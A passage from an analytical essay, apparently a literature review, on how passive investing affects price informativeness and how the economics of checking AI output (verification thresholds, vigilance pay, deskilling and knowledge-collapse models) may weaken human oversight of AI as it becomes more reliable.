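The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation reviewed the evidence in May 2020 and called it mixed, but concluded that index investing "has not had negative effects" on price efficiency or financial stability. That conclusion is stronger than mixed evidence can support. On prices, the committee looked at whether shares jump in price when they join an index, whether shares in the same index move together, and how exchange-traded funds affect efficiency. None of these directly measures how much research on individual companies reaches prices. The review also came out before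 the published versions of the two most relevant studies, by Sammon and by Haddad and colleagues. For the growth and size of index investing, it relied heavily on figures from the Investment Company Institute and BlackRock, a large seller of index funds.

### How far other investors step in

Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025), in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, found that when some investors stop investing actively, the remaining active investors offset about two thirds of the effect.

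They measured elasticity, which is how much more of a stock investors buy when its price falls. An investor with high elasticity buys heavily when a stock looks cheap, which helps to correct the price. A passive investor ignores the price and so has an elasticity of zero. If other investors respond to passive investing by trading more aggressively, the market's overall elasticity may hardly change.

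Each investor's reaction is hard to isolate because all investors react to each other. Haddad and colleagues dealt with this by comparing how aggressively the same investor traded in shares where its competitors were aggressive and in shares where they were not. They found that when the overall elasticity for a share is 1 unit lower, an individual investor's elasticity is about 3 units higher.

A 2024 draft of the paper applied this to the rise of passive investing. Active investing had shrunk by 32% over 20 years, which would have reduced elasticity by 32% if nobody had reacted. With the reaction, elasticity fell by an estimated 11%. Haddad and colleagues got a similar answer without the full model by checking whether elasticity changed more for shares whose passive ownership had changed more.

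The two-thirds figure describes trading and bears only indirectly on information. An investor who buys because a price has dropped may know nothing new about the company. Haddad and colleagues argue that lower elasticity usually goes with less informative and more volatile prices, and found this pattern when comparing different shares. Even so, an 11% fall in elasticity does not necessarily mean an 11% loss of information.

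Some of the rewards for stepping in go to people who don't study companies. Sammon recalls reading about a 20-person team at an investment bank that made about $200 million a year by buying shares before they joined an index. Such a team researches what index funds will buy, which adds little to anyone's knowledge of the companies. It is also unclear whether the remaining active funds have benefited. Klement (2026), in *Index funds make active managers worse*, reports that Hannah Unterberg of the University of California, Irvine, found no improvement in their results, though in theory they should improve as competition thins out.

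Groups with a commercial interest have picked out the results that suit them. In *Study: More Active Investing Drives Greater Market Efficiency* (2022), the Investment Adviser Association, a trade body, presented an early version of Haddad and colleagues' paper as support for active investors. The association also helped pay for the academic journal access used for *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024), a review of the effects of passive investing. Haddad had funding from a university centre named after a founder of BlackRock, but his finding is not favourable to index funds.

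### Gradual loss or sudden collapse

In the studies that find harm, prices lose information gradually. Passive ownership has grown for decades, and prices still predict earnings. But no study has covered a market in which nearly everyone invests passively, so predictions about such a market have to come from theory.

Haddad and colleagues note that a rise in passive investing does not affect price informativeness in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, as Coles and colleagues showed in 2022. In the orchard example, about 29% of traders buy the survey. If other traders turn passive and hold a fixed number of shares, 29% of traders are still informed and the price is as informative as before. This can continue until 71% of traders are passive. At that point all the remaining traders are informed, so there are no uninformed traders left to replace any who turn passive.

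Haddad and colleagues' equations give a different pattern. The table compares the two patterns, assuming for simplicity that all active investors are alike and keep reacting as strongly as they do now.

| Passive share | Informativeness in the orchard market | Elasticity from Haddad and colleagues' equations (no passive investors = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.895 | 100 |
| 32% | 0.895 | 89 |
| 50% | 0.895 | 80 |
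| 75% | 0.86 | 57 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 31 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 17 |

The columns measure different things, but neither shows a sudden collapse at the levels of passive ownership seen so far. In both, the losses become much steeper once few active investors remain. There would be less warning in the orchard market, because the price stays equally informative until no one else is willing to step in. Haddad and colleagues find that some of the loss begins straight away, so their estimates fit the real market better.

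Existing data cover only the upper part of the table. Even the highest estimate puts the passive share of the US market at about two fifths. Buss and Sundaresan cite a 2017 figure of 36.6% for the company with the highest passive ownership among the 3,000 largest. Yu's thesis sets out to test whether the effect changes once index ownership passes a certain level, but average index ownership in its sample is only about 12% even in 2023.

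Investors could at least notice if the losses became steeper. Companies announce their earnings every quarter, whether or not anyone has studied the company, and each announcement shows how much information the price had not reflected.

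## Who gains from checking an AI

An investor who thinks the market has misjudged a company can trade its shares and profit if she is right, so research becomes more attractive when other investors stop doing it. An engineer who suspects that an AI has made a mistake has no such market, so something else has to reward her for checking. If nothing does, the first part of premise 4 is correct, and no reward draws people back to checking once it becomes rare.

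The two situations do have a lot in common.

| Share market | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Share price, which anyone can read for free | AI output, which anyone can accept without effort |
| Informed trader | Checker |
| Cost of research | Cost of a check |
| Trading profit | Reward for a caught error |

In both cases, people get information without effort that is usually right, and each person can do well by relying on it. The comparison holds less well in the last row.

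### Where the comparison breaks

Traders like those who bought the orchard survey profit from other people's ignorance. A checker who stops a faulty billing change mostly helps others, such as the customers it would have overcharged and the colleagues who would have had to fix it. Some checkers are closer to traders. A short seller, who bets that a share price will fall, could make money by discovering that a company's main product runs on faulty AI-written code. But short sellers only look for errors big enough to move a share price.

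An informed trade also moves the price immediately for everyone, whereas an engineer who rejects an agent's change corrects only that change. The agent may make the same mistake for another customer unless the developer receives her correction and trains on it, in which case the developer gets most of the benefit.

Many AI errors never come to light, unlike market errors, which eventually show up in investors' returns. If an AI rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid, nobody finds out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because they verify cases selectively and experiment little.

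Perhaps the most important difference between a share price and an AI is where the accuracy comes from. A share price is accurate because traders do research. If they stop, the price becomes less accurate, and research pays well again. An AI's accuracy comes mainly from its training, so if every engineer stopped reading the billing agent's code tonight, the agent would still be right 98% of the time tomorrow. This is good for customers, but it also means the reward for checking hardly rises when checkers leave.

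A reviewer's reward for checking an AI agent's work rises when other people stop checking, but only up to a limit set by the agent's error rate. Suppose she earns $1,000 for each error she catches, and the agent makes 2 errors in every 100 changes. If she is the only reviewer and catches half of the errors, she earns an average of $10 per change. If a colleague has already caught half of the errors and she catches half of the rest, she earns $5. Her reward therefore doubles if the colleague stops checking, but it can't rise above $10. If the agent's error rate falls to 2 in every 1,000 changes, the most she can earn is $1 per change.

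### When a check is worth the effort

Let *c* be the cost of a check and *b* what the checker gains from each error she catches. With an error rate of *p* and a catch rate of *s*, a check earns her *psb* on average. She will check only if

psb > c, or equivalently p > c/(sb).

Suppose that a check costs $5, that she catches half of the errors, and that each error she catches earns her $1,000. She then stops checking when the error rate falls below 1%. If each error costs society $20,000, checking is worthwhile for society until the error rate falls below 0.05%.

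| Error rate | Errors caught in 10,000 checks | Cost of checks | Checker's reward | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 1% | 50 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.5% | 25 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.05% | 2.5 | $50,000 | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | $50,000 | $500 | $10,000 |

Between 0.05% and 1%, people skip checks that would be worth more to society than they cost. The checker receives only a twentieth of the benefit, so her threshold is 20 times society's. Cheaper checks would lower both thresholds without changing that ratio. At $1 a check, for example, she would stop checking below 0.2%, though checks would benefit society down to 0.01%.

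When the error rate is below 0.05%, a check costs more than the harm it prevents by catching errors. Skipping it would seem sensible for everyone if catching errors were its only benefit, but checks also provide information about the error rate. The engineering team lacked that information when its agent got worse after an update.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for readers, who can trust a piece of work, check it or ignore it. If checking always reveals the truth, it is at least as good as trusting when the chance that the work is right is at most 1 − c/d, where c is the effort of checking and d is the damage from an error. But if the work is very unlikely to be right, the reader does better to ignore it. People therefore check AI most when its quality is in between. The paper also finds that when attention is scarce, this middle range widens only if the attention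 needed for checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. AI greatly reduces the effort of writing, so the range could shrink even while checking tools improve.

People may not stop checking as suddenly as the formula implies. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people reduced their effort when the AI was confident, which supports the direction of the formula but doesn't establish a sharp cut-off.

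### Why vigilance gets more expensive

A company that wants people to check an AI's work could pay them to do it. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argued in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Yin, Su and Li proved a more general version of this claim in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

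The employer can find out whether the finished work is right, but not how hard the reviewer looked, so it pays her for each correct output. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything gets paid for 99 outputs in 100, while one who checks each output and corrects half of the errors gets paid for 99.5. Each check costs her $5 and raises her chance of payment by half a percentage point, so she needs at least $1,000 per correct output for checking to be worthwhile. The employer has to pay this on almost every output, including those the AI got right by itself.

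| AI error rate | Average pay needed per output | Harm one check avoids, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $195 | $500 |
| 1% | $995 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $9,995 | $10 |

Even a company that bore the full $20,000 cost of every error would abandon this scheme once the error rate fell to about 3%, although the checks themselves are worth having until the rate falls to 0.05%. Most of the money would go to rewarding the reviewer for the AI's accuracy.

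Employers have other ways to pay people, such as a bonus for a month without errors. Yin and colleagues show that the required payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer, under any rule based only on the accuracy of finished work. But the minimum they derive for these rules rises far more slowly than a fixed payment per correct output. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the minimum doubles for a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, while the fixed payment rises a hundredfold. A real scheme might cost much more than the minimum, but the slower growth leaves some hope for well-designed pay.

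The employer could also pay only for caught errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would have to offer $10,000 for each one. A reviewer who checked everything would earn that once in 2,000 outputs, or $5 per output on average, which is what each check costs her. But she might wait months for a payment. She would also have a strong reason to dispute good work, and someone would have to decide which of her objections were right.

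Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. If the employer plants a mistake in 2% of tasks and pays $500 for each one caught, checking earns the reviewer $5 per task on average, however reliable the AI is. In their simulations, this cut the budget needed for a survey estimate by about 80%. But the simulated workers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, and the scheme fails if real workers can recognise a planted error without checking.

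According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon expect that companies facing the cost of vigilance might delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, so that people can concentrate on the tasks it does badly.

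The threshold formula shows why this would help. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 10,000 outputs, a rate of 0.5%, which is too low for checking to pay the reviewer in the example. If a warning flags 1,000 outputs that contain 40 of the errors, the error rate among them is 4%, and a $5 check earns her $20. The other 9,000 outputs contain 10 errors, a rate of about 0.11%. Nobody has a private reason to check those, although society would still gain from checking them.

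*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in finance. In the paper's model, better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so employers have to pay more to prevent shirking. Some finance workers could therefore earn more because of AI, contrary to the usual prediction that it lowers their pay.

Employers may decide that careful work isn't worth paying for. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for acceptable work more than the effort needed for careful work. Suppose careful work always produces something worth $500 and acceptable work does so 80% of the time. Suppose also that the employer pays only for success and the worker has no better job available.

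| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's effort cost, careful work | $40 | $35 |
| Worker's effort cost, acceptable work | $20 | $5 |
| Pay needed to get careful work | $100 | $150 |
| Employer's profit from careful work | $400 | $350 |
| Employer's profit from acceptable work | $380 | $395 |

Before AI, the employer pays for careful work and makes $400, while the worker comes out $60 ahead after the cost of her effort. With AI, the employer settles for acceptable work and makes $395, and the worker only breaks even. Both are worse off, even though AI has made every kind of work easier. The jobs that disappear in the model are those Fahn and colleagues call "good jobs", which rely on judgement, verification and responsibility for quality. This outcome depends on AI helping more with acceptable work than with careful work. They cite studies of writing and customer support as evidence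 for that assumption, but it need not hold for checking tools.

### Doing the work, checking it or accepting it

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, consider a worker who chooses whether to do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or accept the AI's result unchecked. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. She knows exactly how good the AI is, so their main results don't depend on misplaced trust.

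In the paper's illustrative example, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to her employer. She succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Suppose she can't spot any AI errors, and doing the task by hand takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. Working by hand raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units to her. That is more than the effort, so she does the task herself.

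Now suppose the AI's success rate rises to 70%. Working by hand is worth only 0.7 units to her, so she hands every task to the AI, and the overall success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Her employer loses 1.3 units per task from the extra failures and gets back only 0.3, the part of her effort cost that it used to bear. The better AI leaves the employer worse off, even though the worker judged her own interests correctly.

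She also switches abruptly from doing everything by hand to doing nothing by hand as soon as the AI is good enough. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) similarly derives a level of AI proficiency above which a rational user makes no effort. In an extension by Huang and colleagues, relying heavily on AI carries a growing penalty of its own and the switch becomes gradual, so the change need not be abrupt in a real workplace.

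In the model, workers who are good at spotting errors delegate the task to AI and check the result, and their employers can gain a lot. But some workers with middling skills check well enough to want to delegate, though too poorly for their employer to benefit.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on a clinician who read 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician was completely right on 17 cases. With AI, the clinician was completely right on 15 and took about a third less time. The AI by itself was right on 14. These results fit the idea that the clinician saved effort and lost accuracy, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance. The researchers present the example as a way to connect their model to data, not as a test of the model.

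All of this can happen even when people judge AI accurately, and overconfidence makes it worse. In Qi and Wang's model, a larger AI always improves joint results when people judge it correctly, but people who overrate it can withdraw so much effort that, over some range, a larger AI makes those results worse.

### Cheaper work and scarcer checkers

So far the cost of checking has stayed the same while AI improved. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares how the costs of automating a task and verifying the result change over time. Companies automate a task when an AI can do it for less than a person's wage. They verify the result only if that costs less than their verification budget, the most they are willing to pay for safety on the task. Tasks fall into four kinds, depending on which of these two conditions they meet.

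| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power makes automation cheaper and moves tasks into the top row. Checking depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly, so many of the newly automated tasks end up in the runaway risk zone. Companies still use AI for these tasks because they save on wages and other people bear part of the risk.

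In the model, the cost of verification is the expert's wage multiplied by how long the truth takes to emerge, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer can learn within seconds whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up will succeed. Catalini and colleagues count the waiting time as a cost because the expert remains responsible for the outcome until it is known. This probably overstates the cost of checking long-term decisions, since a reviewer can find a false assumption in a business plan in an afternoon without taking responsibility for how the company fares. Catalini and colleagues do recognise that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much cheaper to check than to produce.

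Experience might shrink because people learn to judge work partly by doing routine versions of it, and AI now does much of that routine work. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the simpler version of their model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If routine work fell by two thirds and nothing replaced it, experience would eventually fall by two thirds, and verification would cost three times as much at the same wage. A $5 check would cost $15, and the checker in the earlier example would stop checking at an error rate of 3% instead of 1%.

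Higher pay for scarce experts should attract more people to checking. This is the closest the market comes to correcting the shortage, but it is slow, because experience takes years to build and beginners need an employer who will let them practise. Catalini and colleagues think AI-generated simulations could provide some of that practice. They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts' corrections become training data for the AI that replaces them. Experts who expect this have less reason to make a career of checking.

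The evidence for the missing junior loop is still indirect. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where AI mostly replaced work instead of assisting it. Catalini told Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that "the ladder is breaking." But the 16% figure measures employment, not whether anyone has become worse at checking. The model's equations are also assumptions, so they can't show how quickly checking will become more expensive.

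### Ways to raise the reward

A higher reward for checking, *b*, is compatible with these models. Employers, courts and customers can raise it, and in some places they already do.

Even tiny financial stakes made people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments somewhat better at resisting the AI's wrong answers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) also treats over-reliance on AI as partly a matter of incentives.

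Bounties reward people directly for catching errors. Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and data-labelling companies often include questions with known answers and base workers' bonuses or penalties on their responses. Both arrangements work best when someone can easily confirm that an error is real. People also look for the errors that earn a bounty, so a company that offers $10,000 for reporting a security flaw and nothing for reporting an overcharged customer will mostly receive reports of security flaws.

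Reputation is less dependable, because a reviewer who defers to a reliable AI looks accurate. The earlier checker, who caught 40% of an AI's errors but rejected 5% of its good work, was right on 92.25% of outputs. A colleague who approved everything would have been right on 95%, so a manager ranking reviewers by accuracy would promote the colleague. *TRUST* (2025), which proposes paying people to audit AI reasoning, identifies the same weakness. Since 70–85% of reasoning steps are correct, an auditor can profit by approving everything until their reputation falls too far. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the auditor's reputation would take much longer to fall that far.

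Professional duty can make people check AI output even when they aren't paid for each error they find. For example, lawyers who draft with AI remain responsible for verifying the citations, and doctors who use a diagnostic tool still make the decision. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be too pessimistic, because models of pay leave out the satisfaction of doing a job properly. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study usually checked more than they had to but still missed most of the silent defects, so willingness to check wasn't enough.

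Legal liability changes the company's incentives. Catalini and colleagues show that companies do too little verification when they bear only part of the harm their AI causes, and in the earlier example the checker's share is 5%. They expect companies to hire expert checkers where failure is expensive for the company itself, as in health care, financial services and defence. If the law made a company pay the full $20,000 for each error, the company would want checks at error rates as low as 0.05%, as society does. But the engineer's own reward might still be $1,000 or nothing, so the company would have a reason to solve the problem that Bastani and Cachon describe but would still need to find a way to do it.

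Liability also has to fall on someone who can check. If the developer pays for every mistake, a hospital that uses the system has less to lose by accepting its output unread. Insurance can weaken the incentive to check in the same way, unless the insurer gives a discount to customers who check. But an insurer that pays for failures has its own reason to demand evidence of checks. Catalini and colleagues predict that AI companies will increasingly sell a guarantee along with the work, which Catalini calls "liability as a service". To price the guarantee, a company needs to know how often the AI fails, and it can learn that only if somebody keeps examining the work or the failures come to light.

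Courts and insurers can act only on the errors they hear about. If victims trace only one error in ten to the company, its expected bill per error falls from $20,000 to $2,000. Checking is then no longer worthwhile for the company once the error rate falls below 0.5%, which is ten times the threshold for society.

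## How less checking affects skill, shared knowledge and later AI models

The analysis so far assumes that the checker catches the same share of errors however rarely she checks. If her skill fades without practice, she has even less reason to check. In the earlier example, she caught half of the errors and stopped checking when the error rate fell below 1%. If she caught only 40%, she would stop when it fell below 1.25%, and would then get even less practice.

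### Detection rates in four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer, so a standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of unaided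 colonoscopies (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Differences in patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Chance may also have contributed, because the two clinics with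 the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest drops, and ordinary months tend to follow unusually good ones.

The result is harder to interpret because doctors who had the AI switched on in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors had become so much less watchful that the AI made up only part of the loss, or the patients had fewer adenomas to find.

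Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and probably did not lose the ability to identify adenomas in three months. When discussing other changes over time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such doctors' skills are unlikely to change much so quickly. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, their performance could recover faster than if they had lost skill.

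Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It used a rougher measure, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after using AI was no better than their rate before it.

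The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

The other study followed 53 Japanese doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in colonoscopies done without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, calls this robust evidence but notes that the study covered one centre and that its team included developers of the AI.

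These results make a lasting loss of skill look unlikely among experienced doctors, at least over a few years. They are less reassuring about lapses in attention during regular AI use, and most code reviewers would use AI regularly. The results also don't cover doctors who learn the job with AI from the start.

### When checking takes as much skill as doing the work

How much a loss of skill matters depends on the check. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A student who can't solve a differential equation can still do a bounded check of an AI's solution by putting it back into the equation and seeing whether both sides match. The student needs an unbounded check if the AI has modelled a fish population as growing exponentially when growth should level off as food runs short. She can't find this error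 by substituting numbers into the AI's equation, and has to know something about fish and about the alternative models.

Osano argues that an unbounded check takes nearly as much skill as producing the work, and often more, because a convincing mistake can be harder to spot in someone else's work than to avoid in one's own. The paper cites research in which undergraduates judged a proof's validity partly by its format and use of symbols.

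The claim is stronger for approvals than for rejections. The student has to rule out every serious flaw to approve the fish model, but she needs to find only one to reject it. She might notice that it predicts more fish than the lake could hold, even if she couldn't have built a better model. A less skilled checker can therefore still raise useful objections, but her approval of open-ended work is weak evidence that the work is sound.

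Students might never acquire this competence. Osano cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor. Compared with students who never had the tutor, those students did better in practice but worse in a later exam taken without it. Students who used a version that gave hints and withheld answers did not do worse in the exam. Calculators raised similar fears and turned out mostly harmless, but Osano points out that a calculator can't choose a model or write a proof, so students still had to learn to do both. Osano acknowledges that it is still an open question whether students must do the work by hand before they can check it.

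### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

An engineer who reads an agent's code learns whether the change is right. She also learns a little about how the agent tends to fail, which is useful to her colleagues. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to this kind of shared knowledge when AI removes people's personal reason for making the effort.

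For example, doctors who treat infections in one region need to know both which drugs the local bacteria now resist and what is wrong with each patient. The knowledge about resistance is general, and all of them share it. In the model, knowing about the patient is worthless without this general knowledge. A doctor who investigates a case thoroughly learns a lot about that patient and a tiny amount about resistance. The AI gives her information about the patient but adds nothing to the doctors' shared knowledge of resistance.

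Let X be the precision of the shared knowledge, meaning one divided by the variance of the doctors' best estimate. Next period's precision, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + λ_G I e) + Σ².

Here e is each doctor's effort, I is the number of doctors who pool what they learn, λ_G is how much a unit of effort reveals about resistance, and Σ² is the uncertainty added each period as the bacteria change. Suppose Σ² is 0.25 and the precision X is 2. If the doctors' pooled efforts add 2, precision rises to 4, and the changes in the bacteria then bring it back to 2. If nobody adds anything, precision falls from 2 to 1.33, 1 and 0.8 over the next three periods.

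A doctor chooses her effort by weighing what a little more would cost against what it would gain her. She stops where

Δ × G(X) × λ_I × g(1/σ² + λ_I e + τ) = e^(α−1).

The right-hand side is the added burden of a little more effort, and α sets how steeply it rises. On the left, Δ is the extra value of getting both the patient and the resistance right. G(X) is the probability that an estimate with precision X lands within one unit of the truth, which counts as being right. The remaining terms give the gain in her chance of being right about the patient, and g is the slope of G. Her precision about the patient is the sum of what she knew beforehand (1/σ²), what she learns by her own effort (λ_I e) and what she learns from the AI (τ).

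As the AI becomes more accurate, τ rises, g falls and the doctor investigates less. The region then learns less about resistance, so G(X) falls, which makes investigating even less worthwhile. The condition omits her contribution to shared knowledge because that contribution is too small to make any difference to her.

### When the decline feeds on itself

Whether this spiral can end in complete collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when extra effort brings less benefit. The elasticity of effort, which measures this response, is 1/(α − 1). Its critical value is 4, which corresponds to α = 1.25. At that value, a 10% fall in the benefit of extra effort would reduce effort by about a third.

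The critical value of α depends on how the effort doctors make compares with the effort needed to maintain shared knowledge, X, when little of it is left. If X falls to a hundredth of an already low level, the effort needed to keep it there falls to one ten-thousandth. With α = 1.5, doctors' effort falls only to a hundredth, so knowledge recovers. With α = 1.2, their effort falls to one hundred-thousandth, which is too little, and knowledge is gradually lost.

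If α is above 1.25, any starting stock of knowledge leads to the same healthy level in the long run, though a more accurate AI lowers that level. If α is below 1.25, there can be two stable outcomes, one with plenty of shared knowledge and one with none, with a tipping point between them. A more accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy the healthy outcome disappears.

The results in the table come from these equations with invented values: α = 1.2, Σ² = 0.25, λ_G I = 17,000, and Δ, λ_I and 1/σ² all equal to 1. The doctors start with plenty of shared knowledge, and the first row shows the case without AI.

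| Chance of being right about the patient | Long-run chance of being right about resistance | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 92% | 62.6% |
| 71% | 89% | 63.1% |
| 73% | 86% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 80% | 59.5% |
| 76% | 68% | 51.9% |
| 78% | 0% | 0% |

A slightly helpful AI leaves patients a little better off in the long run, but a more accurate one leaves them worse off. If the AI's accuracy is above about 77%, shared knowledge always collapses in the long run, and it becomes fragile even before accuracy reaches that level. Without AI, shared knowledge recovers as long as the chance of being right about resistance stays above about 4%, but with the AI in the fifth row, that chance has to stay above about 32%.

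The collapse results are theorems about a model, and Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical. Even in the model, knowledge approaches zero but never reaches it.

### Limiting the AI's accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator could add random noise to the AI's advice to make it less precise. If shared knowledge has already run low, the regulator would first suppress all advice, so that people have to investigate for themselves and shared knowledge recovers. It would then allow advice only up to the most beneficial level of accuracy, which is about 71% in the example.

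Under the proposal, today's patients would accept worse advice to benefit later ones, based on parameters that nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) add in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that no developer wants to degrade its own product, and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit or verify it. They think limits might work within particular professions, some of which already regulate how their members give advice.

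They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better, which always raises welfare in the basic version. If ten times as many doctors shared what they learned, the collapse point in the example would rise from 77% to about 85%. The improvement is slow because the accuracy that society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge.

### Who else adds to shared knowledge

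Everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies have overlapping generations, including older people who work to pass on what they know. A grandmother teaches because her family benefits, and a senior doctor might update the region's prescribing guidelines for the sake of her trainees or her reputation. Neither would have a reason to stop if an AI became better at diagnosing individual patients.

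Even a small contribution of this kind changes the result. In the example, doctors add about 9 units of precision each period before the AI arrives. Suppose senior doctors kept adding 1 unit whatever the AI did. With the AI in the last row of the table, the long-run chance of being right about resistance would be about 82% instead of zero, and the chance of being right about both would be 64%.

This is a strong objection to complete collapse, but it assumes a steady supply of senior doctors, who acquired their judgement by investigating cases when they were young. If junior doctors leave that to the AI, or the junior work vanishes, the contribution Robbins relies on would last about one generation.

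AI could also add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds none, and they point to AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in an extension on synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. If AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period, the stock can't fall to zero, for the same reason as with Robbins's senior doctors. More accurate AI advice still lowers the stock, because people cut their effort.

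The amount in that extension does not grow as the AI improves, but real AI systems may get better at discovery and at giving advice at the same time. In another extension, more accurate AI also pools human knowledge better, and the main conclusion holds only if the pooling grows slowly enough. Whether better AI raises or lowers shared knowledge therefore depends on which effect grows faster, and this may differ between fields.

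### What evidence there is

Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort on which collapse depends, and they expect it to vary a lot. Doctors and lawyers have licences, legal liability and reputations to protect, so they may keep making an effort even when they gain little from it. Someone who answers programming questions online for fun has fewer reasons to continue. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that long medical training makes effort less elastic.

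The clearest sign of a decline in shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. This fits the model's prediction that people who get a private answer from AI stop contributing to public knowledge. But the same reasoning may have moved into private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count it.

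Kallel and El Louadi also suggest testing whether AI recommendations eventually get worse in the fields where people rely on them most, as they should if shared knowledge is decaying. That would be a fair test of their simplified version of the model, in which AI draws on shared knowledge. In the original equations, the accuracy of the AI's advice about a particular case stays fixed, but people lose the general knowledge they need to use it, so AI recommendations that stayed accurate for decades would not refute the original model.

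They also argue that people should doubt this warning because earlier ones about writing, printing and calculators proved wrong. That record is some evidence, but they concede that agentic AI differs from those tools because it can replace the reasoning itself.

### Training on judgements that people never made

Deference can also affect later AI models, because developers train them on human judgements of earlier ones. Suppose a developer trains each new model on outputs that people approved, and the new model repeats every error they let through. If p is the current error rate, d the deferring share and s the catch rate, the next model's error rate is

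p′ = p × (1 − (1 − d)s) + n,

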